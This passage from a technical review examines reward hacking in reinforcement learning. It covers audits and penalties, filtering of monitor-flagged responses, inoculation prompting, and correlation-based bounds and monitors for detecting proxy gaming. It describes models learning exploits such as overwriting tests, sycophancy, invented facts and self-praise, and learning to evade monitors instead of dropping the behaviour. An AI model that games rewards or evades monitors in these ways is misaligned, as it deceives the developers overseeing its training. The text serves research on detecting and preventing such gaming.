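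The two aims can still favour the same groups. When all of a group's passes are exploits, the mirrored penalty changes each advantage from A to −A, and the squared changes add up to 4(K − 1) regardless of the number of passes. Missing any such group therefore adds the same noise, but auditing it takes one label per pass. Under the rule for efficient audit rates, the rate for a group with k passes is then proportional to 1/√k, so groups with fewer passes should be audited more often even when the aim is a precise estimate. The rates that Li and colleagues chose to reduce noise in the advantage correction also fell as the number of passes rose. Whether a precise estimate requires auditing groups with many passes more often thus depends on the penalty, the number of labels an audit takes and the mixture of exploits and correct answers.

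Neither approach has been tested where audits are expensive. In both of Li and colleagues' environments, the strong verifier was cheap and they treated it as reliable. They tested models with three and four billion parameters for 40 steps, so they do not know whether gaming would return later. If the strong verifier missed some kinds of gaming, penalising only what it caught would push the policy towards those kinds.

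### Predicting whether audits will work

Li and colleagues tried to predict before training whether a given audit budget would be enough. They had the starting policy respond to about 1,000 prompts, applied the planned audits and penalties, and added up the exploits' advantages. A negative total predicts that exploits will fall below 2% of responses in the last ten steps, and a positive total predicts that they will remain at 10% or more. The prediction was correct in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which the researchers had recorded it before training began.

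Three of the recorded predictions failed, two of them narrowly. In those two runs, exploits were predicted from the total to end below 2%, but they ended at 2.2% and 3.4%. The third failure was in the run with a 10% budget and a penalty of −11.5, where exploits ended at 7.9%. When the researchers continued that run, they used the new total to predict that exploits would stay below 10%, but exploits rose to 40.5%.

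The other three failures came from four runs that used the penalty of −11.5 and audited 40% of the passes. Auditing whole groups at random gave a total barely below zero and did not suppress exploits in either seed. Auditing single passes gave a clearly negative total, but exploits fell in only one seed and ended at 13.7% in the other. A total near zero is therefore weak evidence, and heavy penalties seem to make the prediction less reliable. Li and colleagues did not compare the prediction with a simpler rule, such as predicting failure for every method that chooses its audits at random.

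A more negative total advantage for exploits did not mean better training either. The researchers built a rule that could audit part of a group and that used earlier audit results to decide how many labels each group would get. This rule left exploits at 47.8%, compared with 31.3% for the simpler method, even though it made the total more negative. The total does not account for the directions in which different responses move the policy's weights, and the same penalty can have different effects depending on which exploit in a group receives it.

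Audits can also fail if they start too late. In that last comparison, they began at step 120 of the unaudited run with a budget of 20%, and even the simpler method failed to stop the gaming. The same budget had been enough when audits began at step 80. By step 120, exploits may have spread to groups with many passes, where each label has less effect. In runs where caught exploits got only the fail reward, the share of exploits in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%.

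### Penalising or filtering flagged responses

A developer can use a cheap monitor to check every response and accept some mistakes, instead of auditing a few responses reliably. The developer then has to decide what to do with the responses the monitor flags. *Steering RL Training* compared two options in the LeetCode environment, training Qwen3-4B for 200 steps with three seeds for each method. One option, a penalty, lowered each flagged response's reward by the amount given for correctness. The other, filtering, excluded flagged responses from the calculation of the update.

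With a monitor that was always right, gaming fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with filtering. The policies also solved more problems than one trained in a version of the environment without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Filtering still allowed responses that solved the problem but also replaced the tests, and these became more common during training. The penalty on exploits seems to have discouraged this related behaviour too.

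The researchers then weakened the monitor by reversing some of its verdicts, so that 90% were right in one version and 70% in another. They also tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations, and a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Penalties prevented gaming more reliably than filtering. Across equal numbers of runs, gaming exceeded 20% in one run with a penalty and four with filtering. But penalties harmed programming ability slightly more, lowering the share of problems solved by 2.3 percentage points relative to filtering with an equally good monitor.

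A monitor's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it prevented gaming. With penalties and the 90% accurate monitor, the policy learned the exploit in one of three runs, and gaming averaged 15% across them. The probe was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet gaming stayed at 0%. The judge was right about half the time but still gave some protection, because it flagged 85–95% of the exploits and most of its mistakes were false alarms. The break-even rule may explain why this helped, since an exploit's average reward depends on the share of exploits the monitor catches, while accuracy also counts honest responses. False alarms do a different kind of harm by teaching the policy to avoid features of good solutions. More accurate monitors did lead to better programming, with correlations of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for filtering.

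One of the failures occurred because the penalty was too small. A penalty equal to the reward for correctness leaves a caught exploit with about the same reward as an honest failure, so on a problem the policy cannot solve, any undetected exploit makes gaming worthwhile. In the run where the 90% accurate monitor failed, it missed a few exploits at about step 50. These raised the average reward for exploits above the overall average, so training reinforced them. *Steering RL Training* concludes that the penalty must be large enough to make exploits earn less on average than failures, after allowing for the monitor's mistakes.

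On problems that the policy can sometimes solve, the same penalty works even if the monitor catches fewer exploits. By the earlier formula, if honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, the monitor needs to catch only 60% of exploits to make them less rewarding on average than honest attempts. This is consistent with a later study in the same programming environment, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, in which Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that including easier problems in training can reduce gaming.

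When the monitor raises many false alarms, filtering shrinks the batch, so the exploits it misses have more influence on the update. In one run that used the probe, filtering removed more than half of the responses, and missed exploits came to dominate the updates. A developer who filters therefore needs to track how many responses remain as well as how many exploits the monitor catches.

Some of the results extend beyond programming. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) added medical conversations in which the model earned part of its reward for sycophancy. The best methods performed about as well as training without the loophole, though results varied between runs. Wong and colleagues also added a biography-writing task in which the model could earn reward by inventing facts. Their improved monitors reduced gaming in the medical and biography tasks from 70–100%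 to 0%. However, they also found that penalising outputs that a monitor flags can teach a policy to avoid the flag instead of the behaviour, even when the monitor is highly accurate.

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that invites or permits gaming, then removes it when the model is in use. The developer hopes the model will learn to game only when told to. This method needs neither audits nor a monitor. In the LeetCode environment, its protection was partial and varied widely between runs. Once the instruction was gone, some trained models rarely exploited the loophole, while others did so almost every time.

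The most protective instruction in *Steering RL Training* told the model to pass the tests and described the loophole in detail. It also harmed programming ability the most, and a developer could write it only after discovering the loophole. Earlier work found inoculation prompting effective in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example responses, and at preventing gaming learned during reinforcement learning from leading to other bad behaviour. The LeetCode experiment did not test for that wider effect, so its mixed results do not contradict the earlier findings.

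## What a measured correlation with the truth can guarantee

Audits during training correct the rewards of individual responses. Before training, developers can also use trusted labels to measure how strongly the proxy score correlates with true quality on the base policy's outputs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show that this correlation, r, limits how much true quality can fall when training moves the policy a given distance from the base policy. They call true quality the "true reward", which the policy earns at each step but the developer cannot see during training.

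### Gaming relative to a base policy

An earlier and much stricter definition, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022), calls a proxy unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average true reward. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The proxy ranks them correctly, but it is still hackable. A policy that always gives the middle response averages 1 on both measures. A policy that gives the worst response 60% of the time and the best one 40% of the time has a higher average proxy reward, 1.2, but a lower average true reward, 0.8.

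This happens because both averages are linear functions of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two such functions rank policies differently, some change in the policy raises one and lowers the other. When neither reward is constant and the policy can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Other unhackable proxies exist when the policy must come from a finite set. For instance, the proxy in the example would be unhackable if the policy had to give the same response every time. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem about finite sets and extends the theory to policies that exploit errors in a learned model of their environment. It finds a similar impossibility there, but no exception for finite sets.

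Laidlaw and colleagues judge a proxy only by the behaviour of a base policy. Their definition has two parts:

- A proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits.
- Gaming occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The first part excludes scores that were never reasonable stand-ins for the goal, such as the negative of the true reward. The second sets a threshold for a bad result.

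One example is a traffic simulator in which an algorithm controls a few of the cars joining a highway. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. When everyone drives normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed parks one of its cars on the on-ramp. Traffic on the highway no longer has to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rises, while the drivers behind the parked car wait indefinitely.

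Because of the threshold, this definition does not count every fall in true quality as gaming. In the earlier table with the trick, true quality has fallen by K = 1,000, but this is not gaming because the average is still above the base policy's, which is about 0. The result at K = 10,000 does count, since the average is negative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also adopts this definition and proves that its corrected reward functions are not hackable under it. The paper notes that the definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

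### The lower bound

Let G be the gain in average proxy reward over the base policy and T the gain in average true reward. Each is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

T ≥ (G − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average of (r − 1)² over the base policy's behaviour, where r is the ratio of a behaviour's new probability to its probability under the base policy. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed, 1 if the policy has dropped half of the base policy's behaviour and doubled the probability of the rest, and 4 if it has kept only a fifth and made that fifth five times as likely.

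For example, suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. At a divergence of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have risen, but the correlation can't rule out a fall.

The proof has four steps:

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Call the rescaled proxy P and the rescaled true reward Z.
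2. Under the base policy, P − rZ averages 0 and has variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
3. Under the new policy, its average is G − rT. This equals the base policy's average of P − rZ multiplied by the probability ratio minus 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ².
4. Solving G − rT ≤ √((1 − r²)χ²) for T gives the bound.

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the errors or their independence from quality. It does require that the new policy do only things the base policy sometimes does, because otherwise the probability ratio would be infinite.

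Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward consistent with the correlation:

T ≥ rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

One part of the true reward is proportional to the proxy and rises by rG, while the rest is uncorrelated with the proxy and could fall. Raising the proxy by G accounts for at least G² of the divergence, so only the remainder can reflect changes that lower the uncorrelated part. In the example, the guaranteed gain is now 0.8 at a divergence of 1 and −0.24 at a divergence of 4. However, both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, G²/(1 − r²), which is about 2.8 here, so the tighter bound guarantees larger gains but not at greater distances from the base policy.

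### The bound in the worked example

In the worked example with one grader, the correlation r is 0.71. The χ² divergence of best-of-K selection is (K − 1)²/(2K − 1), so we can compare both bounds with the actual gain in true quality.

| K | Proxy gain | χ² | First bound | Tighter bound | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
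| 8 | 1.42 | 3.27 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 15.25 | −0.98 | −0.88 | 1.46 |

The guarantee holds only up to K = 12, although true quality keeps rising beyond that. The bounds are conservative because they cover every kind of error that would produce the same correlation, including errors concentrated among the highest scores. An ensemble extends the range by raising r. With five graders and ρ = 0.4, r is 0.81 and the guarantee holds up to K = 23.

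Adding the trick, which affects one response in a thousand, lowers r only from 0.71 to 0.68, so the trick is hard to detect from the correlation alone. It is much easier to detect from the χ² divergence, which is 999 for a policy that uses the trick every time, far beyond the range of any guarantee.

### Why χ² and not KL

A KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it grows slowly when a policy makes a rare response much more common. The χ² divergence depends on the ratio itself, so it grows faster.

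Suppose training raises the trick's share of responses from 0.1% to 10% and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is 0.37, less than for best-of-3 selection. The χ² divergence is 9.8, about the same as for best-of-21. A KL penalty would therefore penalise the spread of the trick only lightly.

The choice between KL and χ² divergence also matters when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues showed that such errors can let a policy reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence. This cannot happen with χ² divergence if the scores have finite variance, because G is then at most √χ², which follows from the proof by Laidlaw and colleagues.

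Their bound leads directly to a training objective, which is to maximise

average proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. A stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. The theory gives no similar rule for the strength of a KL penalty.

### Visited states and single actions

In tasks with many steps, the divergence in the bound compares the two policies' occupancy measures (how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there). The usual KL penalty instead compares the policies' action probabilities in the states reached, and small changes in those probabilities can add up over many steps.

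Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator in which a policy gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, but the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy may give only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, so a penalty on differences in their actions stays small. Over time, though, the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, into states that the base policy rarely visits. A penalty on differences in the states visited would reflect this.

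They also prove that almost no penalty that compares only the policies' actions can guarantee an improvement. In their counterexample, the base policy might have a 1% chance of leaving a good state at each step, and the new policy a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their actions in that state is only 0.004, but the new policy spends about a third less time there. The proxy gives more reward for leaving, so the proxy reward rises by more than the penalty while the true reward falls.

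The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, because the response does not affect which prompt comes next. They can differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not test any such models.

A developer can calculate the probability ratio for a chatbot's response directly from the two models. In the simulators, the researchers estimated it by training a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart.

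### Results in five environments

Besides traffic and glucose, Laidlaw and colleagues tested three environments. In one, a policy sets lockdown rules during a simulated pandemic, and the proxy leaves out their political cost. In another, a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. In the third, a chatbot with 1.4 billion parameters is trained on the scores of a reward model with 70 million.

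The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, visited states and actions | χ², visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
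| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy's true reward fell well below the base policy's. The χ² penalty on visited states and actions improved on the base policy in all five environments and beat both KL penalties. Penalties on actions did little in the pandemic and glucose environments. In the pandemic environment, penalising only differences in visited states worked better still, giving a true reward of −10.24 with KL and −10.68 with χ².

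The chatbot's "true reward" is the score from another reward model, which has 8 billion parameters. The researchers found that enough optimisation could game this model too, so they did not train a policy on it. As a separate check, they had GPT-4o mini compare the trained chatbots with the base policy. The five chatbots trained with the χ² penalty won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons. Those trained with the KL penalty won between 11.9% and 53.8%, with the low figure coming from a run that gamed the proxy.

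The χ² penalty was also easier to tune for the chatbot. It improved on the base policy's true reward at five of the nine strengths tested, compared with two of nine for KL. A developer needs this margin for error because, unlike the researchers, they could not choose the best strength by looking at the true reward.

These experiments support the penalty better than they support the guarantee. In the four simulators, the strengths of the best χ² penalties on visited states and actions ranged from 0.02σ to 0.2σ. The formula gives such weak penalties only if r is about 0.98 or higher.

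### Training for the worst case

Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise their tighter bound, so that each policy would do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with r. They also criticised the earlier experiments for training the discriminator too little. The policies still visited some states that the base policy never reached, where the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be. More discriminator training generally reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the discriminator detected no such visits, but it may have missed rare ones.

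The new method usually improved the worst case, but its results on the true reward were mixed. It did better than the original χ² method in the pandemic and glucose environments and worse in the other three. For the chatbot, the true reward was 16.32 with the new method, 16.51 with the original and 16.12 with an ensemble of reward models, compared with 15.97 for the base policy.

Even the policies trained for the worst case had negative worst-case scores in all four simulators, ranging from −1.37 standard deviations for the tomatoes to −268 for traffic. The correlation therefore could not guarantee that any of them was better than the base policy, although all four were. Keeping the base policy would have scored 0, so training did not find the policy with the best worst-case score.

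The penalty's results may also depend on the details of training. Liu and colleagues used the original method in the tomato environment, with penalty strengths from 0.021 to 0.05, and obtained true rewards between 0.1 and 0.8, far below the base policy's reward. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported 8.6 at a strength of 0.025 and 8.0 at 0.05. The reason for the difference is unclear.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and the distance between cars. This assumption rules out many implausible worst cases, and it raised the true reward in the pandemic simulation from −11.01 to −9.90. The advantage shrinks if the true reward depends on features that the developer left out.

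### Measuring r

The bound depends on r, which the developer can estimate only by comparing proxy scores with trusted labels. Liu and colleagues suggest calculating a confidence interval for r and using its lower end. If 100 labelled outputs give a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.86. For a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the guarantee then stops holding at a divergence of about 2.1, compared with 2.8 if the developer had used 0.8.

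A reward model's test error can also give a lower bound on the correlation r. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the model's mean squared error on the base policy's outputs is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. An error of 20% of the variance implies a correlation of at least 0.8. The bound requires scores on the same scale as the true reward, which training on comparisons does not provide.

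Assuming a correlation r that is too high or too low can make the trained policy worse than the base policy. In the traffic environment, where the base policy's true reward was −1,004, Liu and colleagues got −750 by assuming r = 0.3. Assuming 0.9 gave −1,337, probably because the policy trusted the proxy too much, and assuming 0.1 gave −1,428, probably because it was too cautious. They recommend starting with a moderate value if r is unknown, but their evidence comes from only two environments.

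Even a precise estimate of r describes only the base policy's behaviour. The bound accounts for this by weakening as the policy moves away from the base policy, but checking whether the correlation still holds requires new labels.

### The cost of staying close

Penalising distance from the base policy also limits improvement. Since G cannot exceed √χ², the tighter bound cannot guarantee a gain of more than r√χ². At r = 0.8, guaranteeing a gain of two standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 6.25, even if the policy raises the proxy as efficiently as possible. The bound also cannot guarantee any gain from a good strategy that the base policy never uses.

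The pandemic results probably show this drawback. Training on the true reward raised it by 9.61 over the base policy, while training with the χ² penalty on visited states and actions raised it by only 1.09. In the traffic and glucose environments, the same penalty achieved about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some environments a policy can improve both rewards even though the bound never rises above zero. A developer who accepted only guaranteed improvements would have to keep the base policy in those environments. This is less of a problem when the base policy's true reward is already close to the best possible, because any policy with a positive bound is at least as close.

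## Monitoring the correlation while training runs

The bounds in the previous section rely on a correlation that the developer measured on the base policy's responses. A correlation monitor repeats the measurement as the policy changes:

1. Before training, the developer labels a random sample of the base policy's responses and calculates the baseline correlation between score and label.
2. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the developer labels a random sample of new responses to the same kinds of prompt. If the sampling favours some responses, such as those with low-confidence grades, the labels need weights.
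3. The developer calculates r over a window, which can cover one checkpoint or several.
4. If r has fallen too far below the baseline, the developer pauses training, reads the responses and returns to an earlier checkpoint if necessary.

### How many labels a window needs

A correlation from a small sample is imprecise. The usual way to calculate its margin of error is to convert r to

z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

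which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) with n labels if scores and labels are roughly normal. With 50 labels and a measured r of 0.6, z is 0.69 and its 95% interval is 0.41 to 0.98. Converting back gives a range for r of 0.39 to 0.75. If the next checkpoint measured 0.45, the developer would have little reason to worry, because a gap that large appears by chance about a third of the time.

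To distinguish a true correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.4, each of the two windows needs about

3 + 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84)/(0.69 − 0.42))² ≈ 220 labels.

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the baseline sample were very large, it would add almost no error, and each later window would need only about 110 labels. Labelling a large baseline sample is therefore worthwhile in a long training run.

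Checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 2.5% chance of wrongly reporting a fall in the correlation, 20 independent checks have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance near 5% requires a stricter threshold and about 190 labels per window, even with a precise baseline.

Pooling several checkpoints in one window provides more labels but delays the alarm. With 50 labels per checkpoint, a window of 220 labels covers more than four checkpoints, so a new exploit at first affects less than a quarter of the data.

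### Selection lowers the correlation

A fall in r doesn't always mean that the grader has become less reliable. In the worked example with one grader, r is 0.71 over all responses. Among the top 5% by score, the scores have only 14% of their original variance, but quality varies as much as before among responses with the same score. If u is the share of the score's variance that remains, the correlation becomes

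r√u/√(1 − r² + r²u),

or about 0.35. Among the winners of best-of-32 selection it is about 0.44. The grader is the same in every case, so a developer who compared selected responses with an unselected baseline would get a false alarm.

For best-of-K, the developer can avoid this by sampling before selection. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself may start writing responses whose scores vary less, so it helps to also track the average residual. The developer uses the baseline labels to predict quality from score, then checks whether later labels fall below the prediction on average. In the worked example, the predicted quality is half the score, and selecting by score leaves the average residual at zero.

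Monitoring the average residual also takes fewer labels. The residuals in the example have a standard deviation of 0.71, so about 44 labels give an 80% chance of detecting that quality is 0.3 lower than predicted, assuming a precise baseline. But the labels must use the same scale throughout training, and the prediction may be wrong for scores higher than any in the baseline sample.

### Gaming that the correlation misses

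The correlation can also stay high while gaming spreads, because adding the same undeserved bonus to every score leaves r unchanged. An experiment with a known bonus helps show when this matters. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on health questions and instruction-following tasks. One judge scored each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge looked for one chosen feature, such as self-praise, and any response with it earned an extra 0.5.

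Suppose the rubric scores match true quality exactly, have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to self-praise. The table shows what happens as self-praise spreads.

| Responses with self-praise | Average undeserved bonus | Correlation of total score with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The correlation recovers as the last honest responses disappear. A developer who measured it only at the start and end of training would see no problem, but the average residual would show that scores had become 0.5 too high.

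The researchers used two measures to decide when gaming began: the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses that contained the shortcut. They found the first training step at which both exceeded set thresholds, repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds, and took the most common result as the starting point. Other researchers can use this starting point to test how quickly a monitor detects gaming. Developers have no such reference in ordinary training, because they can't separate the bonus from the rest of the score.

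Gaming appeared in six of the eight combinations of task and bias. In those runs, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy did not learn to exploit a preference for a certain tone in the instruction-following tasks or for certain formatting in the health questions. The researchers suspect that it rarely wrote such responses and would have needed more training to discover the bonus. Gaming through tone or particular words tended to start early, and self-praise came later. Checks therefore have to be frequent from the start and continue to the end, because finding no gaming in the first half of a run is weak evidence that there will be none in the second. The experiment treats the rubric judge's score as the truth, so it would not detect gaming of that judge's own biases.

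### Agreement across prompts

A correlation over all responses mixes two kinds of agreement. Scores may be higher for prompts that generally get better responses, and higher for the better responses to a given prompt. Only the second kind helps best-of-K or GRPO, which compare responses to the same prompt.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each, and GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response the judge scored highest achieved 21.0% of the improvement of a perfect choice over a random one. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

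Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The within-prompt correlation therefore contributes only

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

to the overall figure of 0.47. If training made the judge useless at comparing responses to the same prompt and changed nothing else, the overall correlation would still be about 0.41. Detecting that fall with 80% power would take nearly 3,000 labels per window.

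A monitor can avoid the problem by labelling several responses to each prompt and subtracting the prompt's average from both the scores and the labels before calculating r. Otherwise, a change in the mix of easy and hard prompts could alone change r.

Part of the judge's weakness came from ties. It used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of the pairs of similar responses tied. When Landesberg had the same judge compare two responses directly, using 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Five hundred easy pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful response somewhat inflate these figures, and the gains were less consistent in stricter tests with four candidates. The judge was fixed throughout and no policy trained on its scores, so the study shows a flaw in a common measurement but not how the correlation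 changes during training.

### A window monitor in games and simulators

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a monitor for policies that play Atari games, control simulated robots or navigate grids. It calculates the correlation between proxy and true reward over 50 time steps and raises an alarm if the correlation is more than 0.5 below the value expected from early training.

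This rule is cautious. If the expected correlation is 0.8, an alarm requires a measured value below 0.3. With 50 independent observations, false alarms would be extremely rare, but if the true correlation had fallen to 0.4, the alarm would go off in only about 22% of windows. Successive steps in a game also resemble one another, so 50 of them provide less information than 50 independent observations.

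The researchers combined this monitor with five other detectors and tested them on 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled. The detectors caught 81.7% of gaming episodes (recall), and 78.4% of their alarms were right (precision). Gaming occurred in 21.3% of the episodes, which implies that the detectors wrongly flagged about 6% of honest ones. If gaming occurred in only 2% of episodes and the detectors worked equally well, nearly four in five alarms would be false. Precision measured where gaming is common is therefore a poor guide to how reliable alarms will be at the start of training, when a developer most wants a warning.

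The results also depend heavily on knowing the true objective. Two of the six detectors, the correlation monitor and one that tracks the ratio of proxy to true reward, use the true reward. Removing either lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.80 to about 0.76, while removing any other detector left it at 0.79 or higher. Five experts defined the true objectives and revised them over several rounds until they agreed. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is less useful where people disagree about the objective. A developer who could easily measure the true reward exactly could simply train on it, so the harder test for a monitor is whether it works with a small number of hard-to-obtain labels.

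### Stress tests for language-model judges

The same researchers then adapted their approach to language models. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, combined a correlation monitor with a test of what a judge's score depends on. For each response, the test works as follows:

1. Write five versions with different formatting and the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. Let F be the average fall in score.
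2. Write five versions that paraphrase the response or extract its key information while keeping the formatting. Let C be the average fall in score.
3. Flag the response if F/(F + C) exceeds a threshold, here 0.6.

Automatic checks discard versions whose meaning has changed too much. In one example, a judge gave 8.2 out of 10 to a repetitive response full of headers and bullet points, while people gave it 5.1. F was 0.31 and C was −0.12, so the ratio F/(F + C) was 1.63 and the test flagged the response. For a good summary, which the judge gave 8.1 and people gave 7.9, F was 0.08 and C was 0.15, so the ratio was 0.35, below the threshold.

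Akter and colleagues also offer a guarantee that if the ratio exceeds a threshold τ, the score overstates true quality by at least C × τ/(1 − τ), less an allowance for imperfect rewriting. In the gamed example C is negative, so the bound is −0.18 before the allowance and does not establish any overstatement. The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the judge does not underrate the reformatted response. The test is better understood as a useful heuristic, but a sound judge should hardly react to a faithful paraphrase, which makes C small and lets a slight sensitivity to formatting dominate the ratio.

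The researchers tested the detectors on 1,200 pairs of responses that people had labelled, covering four tasks, two model sizes, two training methods and two judges. The abstract reports 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, but these figures match the results for one set-up, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on summaries with GPT-4 as judge. For all 1,200 pairs, the paper reports 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall. Tracking the correlation without the stress test gave an F1 of 0.694, compared with 0.734 for the full system.

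The two methods catch different kinds of gaming. The table shows the share of gamed responses each method detected. The last three rows come from 150 constructed examples of each kind.

| Kind of gaming | Stress test | Correlation monitor | All detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
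| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test needs no new human labels, but it works only on features its designers thought to vary. An invented citation, for example, still raises the judge's score after the answer is reformatted. Catching it requires the correlation monitor, which relies on people who can recognise that the citation is false.

### How early the alarm came

In the summary task, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human judgements fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. For a Llama judge, it fell from 0.79 to 0.58. The monitor raised an alarm when the fall was more than two standard deviations above its average during calibration. This happened at the fourth checkpoint for GPT-4 and the third for Llama. Across the experiments, alarms came a median of three checkpoints before people began to prefer the alternative to the trained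 model's responses.

This evidence of early warning is weaker than it looks, because both reported alarms came during the first five checkpoints, which the published procedure uses only for calibration and which cannot trigger alarms. Five checkpoints are also too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. A threshold of two standard deviations ordinarily gives a false alarm at 2.3% of checkpoints, but the rate rises to about 7% when both the average and the standard deviation are estimated from five normally distributed values.

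It is also unclear how precisely the researchers measured each correlation. Reliably detecting a fall from 0.84 to 0.69, about the size that triggered the GPT-4 alarm, takes roughly 115 labels at each of two checkpoints. The 1,200 labelled pairs would average fewer than four per combination of set-up and checkpoint. The procedure presents human labels as optional after calibration, but updating the correlation with human judgements requires collecting more of those judgements. In the experiments, people labelled responses at all ten checkpoints.

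The researchers also used the alarms to change training. When the detectors flagged more than 10% of a batch, the system lowered the scores of gamed responses by 20%, varied the judge or removed flagged examples. People then preferred the trained model's responses 60.4% of the time, compared with 52.1% without intervention. Extra training without the detectors reached 54.2%, so additional computation explains only a small part of the gain. It is less clear how much each intervention contributed. Lowering the scores alone reached 60.4% in one comparison, but in another, removing judge variation from the full system reduced the result to 57.6%.

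In the games and simulators, combining several changes to the reward and training reduced gaming by 54.6% but lowered performance by 9.1%. According to the 2025 preprint, the trade-off would probably be worse in production, where objectives conflict and policies can adapt to the detectors.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

After an alarm, a developer often corrects the bias that seems responsible, but checking only that bias afterwards can give false reassurance. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with a penalty for long responses. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length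 penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The experiment used four random seeds at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

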